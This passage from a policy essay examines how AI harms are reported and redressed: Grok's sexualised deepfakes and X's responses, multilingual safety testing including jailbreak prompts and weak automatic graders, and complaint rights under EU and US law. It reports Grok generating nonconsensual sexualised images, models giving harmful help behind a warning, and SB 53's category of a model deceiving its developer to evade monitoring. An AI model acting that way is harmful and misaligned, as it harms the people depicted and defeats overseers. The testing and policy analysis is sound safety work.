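Reports from the people pictured, including St. Clair's since 2025, had not been enough to make X act. It did so only after journalists, researchers and several governments had also complained. Their complaints came within the same two weeks, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. The two largest counts appeared on 22 January, after both restrictions, so they cannot have prompted either. The national blocks plausibly prompted the second restriction, which came two days after them, but X may already have been preparing it.

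Musk first treated the problem as misconduct by users, much as Facebook had in Myanmar. X's first restriction then limited the feature to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction and made virtually all of them afterwards. The restriction reduced the total number of images, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images.

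By 13–14 January, the share of images from Grok's account that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. After the second restriction, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the new rules as blocking altered pictures of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, and newly generated ones where they are illegal.

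The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material. This makes any later fall in complaints hard to interpret. Suppose X blocks 1,000 public images, and users make 500 of them in the app instead. Hardly any of the people pictured could find those 500, so complaints might fall almost to zero even though half the images still exist. Outside researchers could count the images on X because they were public, but they cannot count those made in the app.

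In later tests, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In mid-2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a video showing St. Clair dancing in a bikini.

The official investigations have moved more slowly than the restrictions they may have helped bring about. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows the British case still open, with no provisional findings. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include how X handles reports and complaints. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a fine would not compensate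 the people pictured.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings in late January, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, and had not decided the case by early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read the three reports X has produced and found that none assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, which the *Washington Post* reported, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

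### The American 48-hour rule

In January 2026, X had no legal deadline in the United States for removing the images. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, already made it a crime for individuals to post sexually explicit images of others without consent, but its duties on platforms began only on 19 May 2026 (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Since then, platforms have had to give the people depicted a way to request removal, and to take an image down within 48 hours of a request.

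The person in the picture has the right to file, whether or not they are a customer. The deadline would also have made a difference on the claimants' accounts, since St. Clair waited more than seven days and the lead plaintiff in the class action waited three. A fixed limit gives people a definite rule to cite when a platform ignores them or, as Al-Khatahtbeh alleges, hides the image only from the person who reported it.

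But the Act may not cover many of the images that Grok made. Grok usually refused to produce full nudity on X and showed people in underwear or swimwear instead, and it is doubtful how much of that counts as sexually explicit. AI Forensics argues that laws focused on sexually explicit images miss real harm, such as a picture edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. Removing an image also doesn't change the image generator, so someone who gets one picture taken down can find another and have to file again.

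A short deadline can also encourage false removal requests. A platform with two days to decide may find it safer to delete a picture than to investigate, so a politician could get rid of an embarrassing photograph by calling it a fake. This is a serious problem for a platform that doesn't know where a picture came from, but a much smaller one for X, which can look up whether Grok made the image and compare it with the original photograph. A platform can also restore a picture it removed by mistake, whereas the person depicted cannot make people forget what they saw. Asking for proof of identity would deter some false requests, but also victims who do not want to send their documents to the company that published the image.

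The more basic weakness is that the person depicted has to find the image first. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the EU's rules in *Targeted and Ignored*, and it applies equally to the American deadline. They searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, 46 of them women. Few people could run such a search for themselves, let alone repeat it every month.

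Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on their own initiative and to judge success by how many images are prevented. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people, which took effect in early December 2026, is a step in that direction. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much while the Commission has not yet enforced the rules it already had in January.

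## Testing language models in languages the developer does not work in

Without waiting for reports of harm, a developer can ask its model questions in Hausa or Burmese and pay speakers of those languages to check the answers. If the model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer can find out before a parent gives that dose to a child.

Testing also produces a number, which scattered complaints rarely do. James Okong'o, a former fact-checker at the news agency AFP, wrote for Poynter (2025) that his team spent more than three years asking Meta for better ways to flag harmful posts in languages other than English, with no real progress. A company can ignore a test result too. But if it knew, for example, that its model answered 12% of health questions dangerously in Hausa and 3% in English, it could hold back the next version until the Hausa figure fell, and anyone who repeated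 the test could check that it had fallen.

### A joint test in ten languages

Several governments' AI safety institutes ran such a test together and made it public in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

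1. The organisers took 699 prompts from three existing test sets. Of these, 251 tried to talk a model out of its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some were harmless questions, mixed in for comparison.
2. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set. In all, there were more than 6,000 new translations.
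3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not. People at the institutes then graded the answers themselves, and their verdict counted if the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Both models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. This was also true of Mandarin and Japanese, so a shortage of training text cannot be the whole explanation. The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, especially outside English, and best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

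When an answer was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the cause was usually a real difference between the two answers. Graders' subjective judgement explained fewer than a fifth of these cases.

An answer can also be safe only because it is useless. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The model replied in incoherent Telugu, then switched to English and described the life of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The reply revealed nothing about the man, but a model that answers this way is of little use to Telugu speakers. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for awkward cases, and Vij and colleagues recommend adding labels for gibberish and off-topic answers, which were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

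The test used only two models, ran once in most languages and had few graders per language, so Vij and colleagues call the results indicative. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report* describes a similar exercise the institutes have since run on AI agents, covering information leaks, fraud and cybersecurity.

### Translated questions and questions written by speakers

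Translating a test lets developers ask a model the same questions in every language. If the model answers a question safely in French but dangerously in Malay, the language is the likely reason.

Even an accurately translated prompt can be a bad test question. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so copying it there was no longer infringement. Translation software also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct its output heavily.

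Another approach is to have speakers of each language write the prompts. In late 2024, Singapore and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine countries to look for biased stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages. More than 350 took part, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. Someone who grew up near a particular province may know insults about its people that prompts translated from English would miss. But participants differ in skill and in what they try, so the number of failures they find is a poor basis for comparing languages.

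Fixed sets of locally relevant questions are easier to compare. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) offers six, each for a risk specific to India, which its developers prepared with reference to native speakers. It runs on free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so others can repeat the tests. It also combines four kinds of safety and fairness into a single score between 0 and 1, which is convenient for choosing a model but can hide a serious weakness. If the four count equally, a model that scores 0.95 on three and 0.35 on the fourth still gets 0.80 overall.

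In both projects, the organisers still decided which harms to look for. A third approach also gives affected communities a say in that decision and in what counts as a good answer.

### Samiksha: questions from Indian communities

The largest test of this kind in India is Samiksha, a joint project of Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that involves the public in evaluating AI. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health questions in three languages. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes the full version, which covers health, law, finance and education in 11 languages, including Indian English.

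The researchers first interviewed 14 civil society organisations, half of which already ran their own chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Karya then paid native speakers to write questions they would ask an expert or a chatbot, and reviewers rejected any that sounded like exam questions. This produced 23,785 questions. One person wrote that the older women at home wanted a newborn breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevented it, and asked what to do.

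Seventeen models answered the questions, and native speakers graded the answers from 14 of them. The speakers marked any faults in each answer's content or language, then rated how much they would trust it and how well it fitted local conditions. They also compared answers in pairs, choosing "both bad" in nearly a quarter of comparisons and "both good" in less than 1%.

Some of the failures came from assuming where the user lived. When asked in Bengali how to pay an electricity bill online, one model recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. Another answer, about paid leave for training, cited Bangladeshi labour law. Bangladesh was a reasonable guess, because it has more Bengali speakers than India, but the model should have asked where the user lived. The joint test could hardly have found this fault, because it covered crime, privacy and copyright and had no Bengali prompts. Even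 a translated question about electricity bills would have exposed it only if the grader had a particular country in mind.

Other answers were correct but of little use. The answer to a Kannada question about insurance for farmers who lose crops or animals listed the benefits of insurance, but not the government schemes or how to claim. Experts from the civil society organisations reviewed a small sample and had subtler objections. An organisation from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said the models kept recommending careers in technology, although many young people there move to cities to train in beauty and spa work. Health experts warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people may choose the remedy and put off the visit.

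The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of an inadequate answer that could pass an ordinary test. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want him jailed, but asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the domestic violence law. A better answer would give her the number of a confidential women's helpline, or explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him.

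The pilot also tried the cheaper method of adapting English questions. Its researchers had 260 questions from the logs of a working health chatbot translated into Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, but left them out of the evaluation because many depended on earlier messages or named medicines and government schemes that didn't carry over. These questions were unusually hard to adapt, so the failure is only weak evidence against translation in general. Real logs also have an advantage over questions written from scratch, which were mostly less urgent than the ones users actually send. Some of the written questions also followed the examples too closely. After seeing an example about snakebite, several writers asked about rat bites.

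Samiksha has a more serious weakness as a safety test. The pilot's graders found it difficult to judge whether medical answers were accurate, so the full study instead asked graders whether they would trust the answer. An answer that gives the wrong dose in fluent, friendly Kannada might score well. Catching the error would take a nurse or doctor who reads Kannada, but the 11 experts who reviewed answers worked mainly in English. The pilot's question writers also weren't typical of the people whom the feedback loop misses. All 15 used chatbots regularly, none was older than 36, and only one had no education beyond high school.

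No developer appears to have said that it changed a model because of something Samiksha found. The Collective Intelligence Project mentions "signals from AI labs" that the approach is useful, but names no changes. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests in fields such as agriculture and law. It plans to publish the tests and use the results to improve future models. Six months earlier, around the time of the pilot, Anthropic had begun collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, which it says improved its models. None of the 17 models in Samiksha was Anthropic's, so the published results could not have revealed particular faults in Claude. Microsoft was better placed to act, since its researchers helped run the study and one of its models, Phi-4, was in it.

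### When the grader is weak in the language too

Human grading is slow and expensive. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments for Samiksha, while model graders made more than a million. Developers who want to test every new version in dozens of languages will need model graders, but a grader may be as bad at Telugu as the model it is grading.

The joint test measured how often its automatic grader and the human graders disagreed:

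| Language | Share of answers on which model and human graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a named address. The answer described what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The automatic grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it helped someone invade the man's privacy.

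Disagreements on this scale can hide the gap a test is meant to measure. Suppose people would accept 850 of 1,000 answers in English and 750 of 1,000 in another language. An automatic grader catches 90% of the bad answers in English but only half in the other language, and never rejects a good one. It will pass 865 answers in English and 875 in the other language, so the model will look slightly safer in the language where it is less safe.

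Weak language skills alone do not explain the table well. The grader did much worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili, even though models have far more Japanese text to learn from. Each institute graded its own languages, so Japan's graders may have been stricter than Kenya's.

Samiksha's human and automatic graders disagreed over which models were best. Bhat and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.27 between their rankings. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite ones. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so people and automatic graders agreed on the order of about 58, compared with the 45 or 46 expected by chance. In the pilot, which compared scores for individual answers, the correlation between people and automatic graders was only about 0.13. The two automatic graders had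 a correlation of about 0.40 with each other.

The automatic graders and the human raters disagreed most about OpenAI's GPT-5. The automatic graders ranked it first of the 14 models, while people who rated answers one at a time ranked it last. Bhat and colleagues found its answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. But when people compared answers side by side, GPT-5 came second. People rating a single answer ticked its faults, and a long answer contains more faults to tick. The same length may have looked like an advantage when the answer appeared beside a thinner one. The human verdict on GPT-5 therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it, and the automatic graders were not simply wrong.

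Bhat and colleagues made automatic grading more reliable by showing two of their graders examples, in the same language and subject, that people had already marked. This raised one grader's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in that grader's ranking. The other grader had already agreed with people fairly well and improved less.

Disagreement between automatic graders is also a useful warning that their scores may be wrong. In English, the graders gave similar scores to more than 98% of answers, but in Assamese one pair did so for only 86%. A developer could send the disputed answers to a native speaker. It would still need people to check a random sample of the others, because graders can make the same mistakes.

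### Where English is still ahead

The models in the joint test date from 2024, and the gap has since narrowed in some widely spoken languages. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found only minimal differences in how often the model answered safely. All seven languages have more training text than Assamese.

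Samiksha suggests a similar pattern for everyday questions. On a scale from 1 to 3, human graders gave Hindi answers an average of 2.65 and Indian English answers 2.61. Different people graded different questions in each language, so this does not prove that the models were better in Hindi, but there was no sign of a large gap. The choice of model mattered much more in Assamese, where the best and worst models were 0.73 points apart, compared with 0.4 in Indian English. The models in Samiksha are no longer the latest, but Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that AI models still performed better in English than in Indian languages.

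A count of harmful answers would miss some differences between languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research from July found that Claude tends to challenge a user's assumptions in English and Russian, while in Indonesian it carries out the request without mentioning its uncertainty. An Indonesian speaker could get the same wrong answer as an English speaker but with less warning that it might be wrong.

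Nobody can yet track the gap between languages closely from year to year. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers mostly report their own results on different tests, and that no test of Indian languages has become standard. A developer can therefore report results from whichever test its model does best on.

### Harms that a test will miss

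A test easily finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Samiksha had about 540 questions for each subject in each language. A fault that affects one answer in 50 would almost certainly appear at least once. One that affects one answer in 1,000 would have a 58% chance of not appearing. Yet if a million people each asked one such question, that fault would affect about 1,000 of them.

A fixed test also goes out of date. One written before the war in Tigray would have treated "junta" as an ordinary political word rather than an insult to Tigrayans. Okong'o describes false Amharic posts claiming that Ethiopian troops had seized the Eritrean port of Assab, a rumour that no earlier test could have included. Samiksha's pilot took about three months for three languages, while the chain messages in Myanmar caused violence within days. People who follow local events could add new questions every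 week, but in the first hours of a rumour the developer would still depend on someone reporting it.

Most of these tests also judge one answer at a time. A chatbot can encourage a delusion over months without giving any answer a grader would reject, which is one reason to monitor live conversations as well.

Often the harm comes mainly from how people use a system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and linked most of the harm to misuse, poor oversight or the setting in which people used the system, rather than to defects in the model. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Better testing might have made such mistakes rarer, but a person checking the picture before the police acted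 could have prevented the arrest. The researchers call their findings on causes provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately. News reports may also cover misuse more than less visible faults.

Better test questions for chatbots would also not protect people whom software evaluates without their input. To find a false match like Bismillah Bee's in advance, Telangana would have had to run its program on families whose property it had already checked and count how many the program linked to a stranger's car.

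## Rights to complain under European and American law

Tests and monitoring find only what a developer decides to look for, but a legal right to complain lets harmed people raise problems themselves. European Union law now gives people several such rights, mostly against online platforms. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but these deal with catastrophes and offer little to someone with an ordinary complaint.

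A law can require an institution to deal with harm without giving the harmed person a way to enforce that duty. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such duties from rights that a person can invoke. For example, a North Carolina document directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable right. A person whom an agency fails to notify therefore has no claim under that document.

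### Complaints against platforms: the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers services that store or spread what users post, including Facebook and X. It applies to any company that offers such a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Article 16 of the Act requires these services to let "any individual or entity" report content they consider illegal, even without an account. Illegal content means anything that breaks EU or member state law, so a post that only breaks the platform's own rules does not qualify. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The platform must confirm receipt, decide without arbitrariness or undue delay, and tell the sender the result and how to challenge it. A platform that closed notices unread after a fixed time, as Meta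 did with some user reports in 2023, would struggle to meet that standard.

EU law generally protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they don't know about. A notice that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge, so platforms have a reason to take such notices seriously. But the Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours or days for handling them.

Article 20 gives people six months to appeal a decision within the platform, free of charge. They can appeal whether the platform removed their post or rejected their notice. The platform must reverse decisions that prove wrong, and it may not leave appeals entirely to software. The right to appeal could matter a great deal, since Facebook accepted a larger share of appeals than of first reports in Human Rights Myanmar's test.

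Under Article 21, the same people can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the fees if it loses, and the complainant pays little or nothing. But the platform does not have to follow the decision, so a complainant who wants a binding one must go to court. Ninety days is also far too long in an emergency like the one Abrham Meareg reported.

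Platforms must publish how many appeals they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures cover only people who appealed. If a platform wrongly rejects 100,000 notices and 1,000 of the senders appeal, it could correct all 1,000 of those decisions and still leave 99,000 mistakes uncorrected.

Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. They resemble Meta's Trusted Partners, but they are chosen by a national regulator rather than by the platform, and they must publish yearly reports on their notices. Their notices get priority only when they concern illegal content, and only organisations established in the EU can apply. Small platforms are exempt from Articles 20 to 22.

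If a platform ignores these rules, a user can complain to the regulator in the EU country where they are located. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Act, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms.

### Complaints about AI systems: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for others, which it calls high-risk. High-risk uses include scoring people for credit and helping decide whether they get public benefits. Three of the Act's provisions concern harm that appears once a system is in use.

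Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the developer, in most cases) to report serious incidents to a national authority. The usual limit is 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*).

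A harmed person cannot file such a report, and a provider can report only what it knows about. Article 73 might therefore never apply to a biased credit-scoring system if nobody notices the bias. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report separately to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is responsible for combining or publishing the two sets of reports.

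Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, even if they have not been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it does not have to open a case or obtain anything for whoever complained.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as a bank, relies on a system from the high-risk list to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to change the decision, but an explanation may be enough to expose a mistake. In Bismillah Bee's case, a car's registration number was enough.

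The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments delayed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 73, 85 and 86 are in a later chapter, so their original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain, and its supplier could argue that it does not yet have one whose incidents it must report.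 Article 85 is more useful in the meantime, because people can already complain about banned practices. The 2026 amendments added a ban that covers generating sexual or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Reports of catastrophe: California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

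One small provision creates something like a feedback channel. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a way for people to contact the developer and a list of the languages the model supports. The law does not require anyone to answer, or the contact route to work in those languages, so a developer could list Amharic as a supported language and read only English messages.

The main reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

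- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

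Developers must report these to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. They need not be Californians or customers, but they must explain why the event qualifies, which is hard without access to the developer's records. The state must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats what happens after a report as one of seven basic choices in designing such a system, and California has left that choice to its officials for reports from the public.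 SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check how many the state ignored.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed or operated in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules and enforce them. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

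### Why most harm falls below the threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime (such as murder or theft) without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

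These conditions exclude large harms as well as small ones. Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of parents a dangerous dose of medicine, and 100 children die in 100 different homes. The death toll would be twice the threshold, but there would be no single incident, and the chatbot would have done none of the three things. The atrocities in Myanmar killed thousands of people, but Facebook's ranking system was not a frontier model and did none of the three things either. Grok's millions of sexualised images and Telangana's cancelled ration cards do not come close to qualifying. Mengesha and colleagues similarly conclude that both states' laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

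A narrow law has some advantages. An office that received every complaint about a chatbot might overlook the one about a biological weapon, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, advised basing thresholds on a policy's goals and mentioned the number of users as a possible measure. A threshold based on users could have covered a widely used chatbot trained with less computing power, but the law would still have excluded most everyday harm unless the state had also widened its definition of an incident.

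Other American laws cover some of the remaining harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or decisions about consumers. These protections can change quickly. Gaikwad and colleagues note that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. They also describe a 2024 federal memorandum that directed government agencies to give people notice that AI was involved, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but removed notice and opt-out, so someone can have a right to appeal without learning that AI was involved.

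### Four people

The table shows how these laws would apply to four people if each were harmed in December 2026. The woman in the third column lives in France, and an image of her is public on X.

| Right | Ethiopian named in a Facebook post | Indian refused a ration card | Woman pictured in a generated image | EU resident refused a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the platform (Article 16) | On paper, if the post is illegal in an EU country | No | Yes, if the image is illegal | No |
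| Appeal and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | On paper, but hard to enforce | No | Yes | No |
| Help from an EU trusted flagger (Article 22) | Only if one takes up the case | No | Yes, if one takes up the case | No |
| Complaint under the AI Act (Article 85) | No breach to complain about | No breach to complain about | Yes, if the image falls under the new ban | Yes, if someone broke the Act |
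| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | No | No | No | Yes, but probably not until December 2027 |
| Report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Harm does not qualify | Harm does not qualify | Harm does not qualify | Harm does not qualify |

Article 73 is missing from the table because it gives none of the four anything to use.

The Ethiopian, Abrham Meareg, has weaker rights than the first column suggests. Several EU countries make it a crime to incite violence against an ethnic group, so he might have been able to show that some of the posts and comments about his father were illegal there. But Facebook could then comply by hiding them only from readers in the EU, and the men who killed his father were in Bahir Dar. A notice might still help indirectly, because a reviewer who read it could decide that the post also broke Facebook's own rules and remove it everywhere. If Facebook ignored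 the notice, Abrham could not use the complaint route to a European regulator, which is open only to users located in the EU.

Bismillah Bee would have had better protection in Spain. The AI Act classes software that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so a claimant there should eventually be able to demand an explanation. India has no general AI law and no duty to report AI incidents, as Agarwal and Nene explain. If Posidex sold its matching software to a Spanish city to help decide who gets benefits, the company would have to report serious incidents in Spain but not in Hyderabad.

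The woman in France has the most options, though a notice works only for images she has found. A complaint under Article 85 concerns the image generator itself, so it could lead to action against the generator even if she never finds all the images. An American in her position could use the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule if the image is explicit enough.

EU data protection law already lets people such as the loan applicant contest significant decisions that software makes alone and ask for a human to review them. From December 2027, Article 86 will add the most protection in cases where a bank employee formally makes the decision but relies on the software's score.

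### Redress in 135 countries

For people outside the EU, much depends on what their own governments provide. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The assessment covered both government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies or guidelines) on access to redress when AI causes harm and practical government initiatives on the subject.

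| Region | Countries assessed | Framework covers redress | Government initiative on redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 78% | 50% |
| Northern America | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Middle East | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Africa | 39 | 33% | 13% |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| South and Central America | 14 | 21% | 0% |
| Caribbean | 8 | 13% | 0% |
| All | 135 | 43% | 24% |

Even these figures overstate what people can use, because a framework can be a non-binding strategy document. Across all the topics in the index, 78% of the framework coverage in developing countries was non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones. For EU countries, the researchers accepted the AI Act as a binding framework on redress, but they finished collecting evidence ten months before the EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules.

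People also need to know that a system exists before they can complain about it. Only 18% of the countries had frameworks that required governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any topic.

Some countries outside Europe have created legal rights to challenge automated decisions. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means and ask for human intervention. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. These laws could help someone in Bismillah Bee's position, but probably not someone in Abrham's, because a person wrote the posts about his father.

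### Extending complaint rights beyond the EU

The strongest reason to extend the European rights is that the largest platforms already have the necessary procedures. Meta has to accept notices and hear appeals from people in Europe, and it could do the same for people in Ethiopia. Relying on Ethiopia's government to secure these rights may not work, because a small or poor country has little bargaining power over a company whose services its people depend on. Adams and colleagues warn that AI systems may cross borders more easily than rights and remedies do.

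Jurisdiction is the obvious legal objection. Courts usually want some link between a case and their territory, and in Abrham's lawsuit the Kenyan court found one in Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi. The EU already regulates foreign companies under the AI Act, but on the basis that they sell or use AI in Europe. A right for Ethiopians to complain would need another basis, such as Meta's European headquarters in Dublin. This seems possible, since many countries already prosecute companies based in their territory for paying bribes abroad. An Irish regulator would find it difficult to collect evidence about harm in Ethiopia, but it could examine Meta's records to check whether the company had read and answered a complaint.

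Cost is a weaker objection for a company of Meta's size. If the extension brought 100,000 more complaints a year and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 15 full-time staff. Ten times as many complaints would require only about 150 staff. Finding reviewers who read Tigrinya and understand local politics would be harder than paying them. The burden could be serious for a small developer, which is a good reason to keep the Act's exemption for small platforms. European taxpayers might also ask why their regulators should spend time on complaints from abroad.

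The conflict with local speech law is much harder to resolve. If European law determined which posts were illegal in Ethiopia, European legislators who do not answer to Ethiopians would control what they could read. Using Ethiopian law instead would give a government at war another way to silence its critics. Adams and colleagues also worry that poorer countries will adopt standards they had little part in shaping.

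The EU could avoid most of this conflict by extending its complaint procedure, but not its speech law, to people outside Europe. Anyone named or pictured in a post could then demand that a human review it under the platform's own worldwide rules, give reasons, and hear an appeal in a language the complainant understands. This would give them less protection than Europeans have, because a company can loosen its rules, as Meta did in January 2025, and then correctly reject the complaint under the new ones. The procedure would work best for threats against named people, which platforms' rules and most countries' laws already forbid. The EU would also need to set a deadline in hours for complaints about these threats.

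## Incident databases and public reporting: proposals for measuring unreported harm

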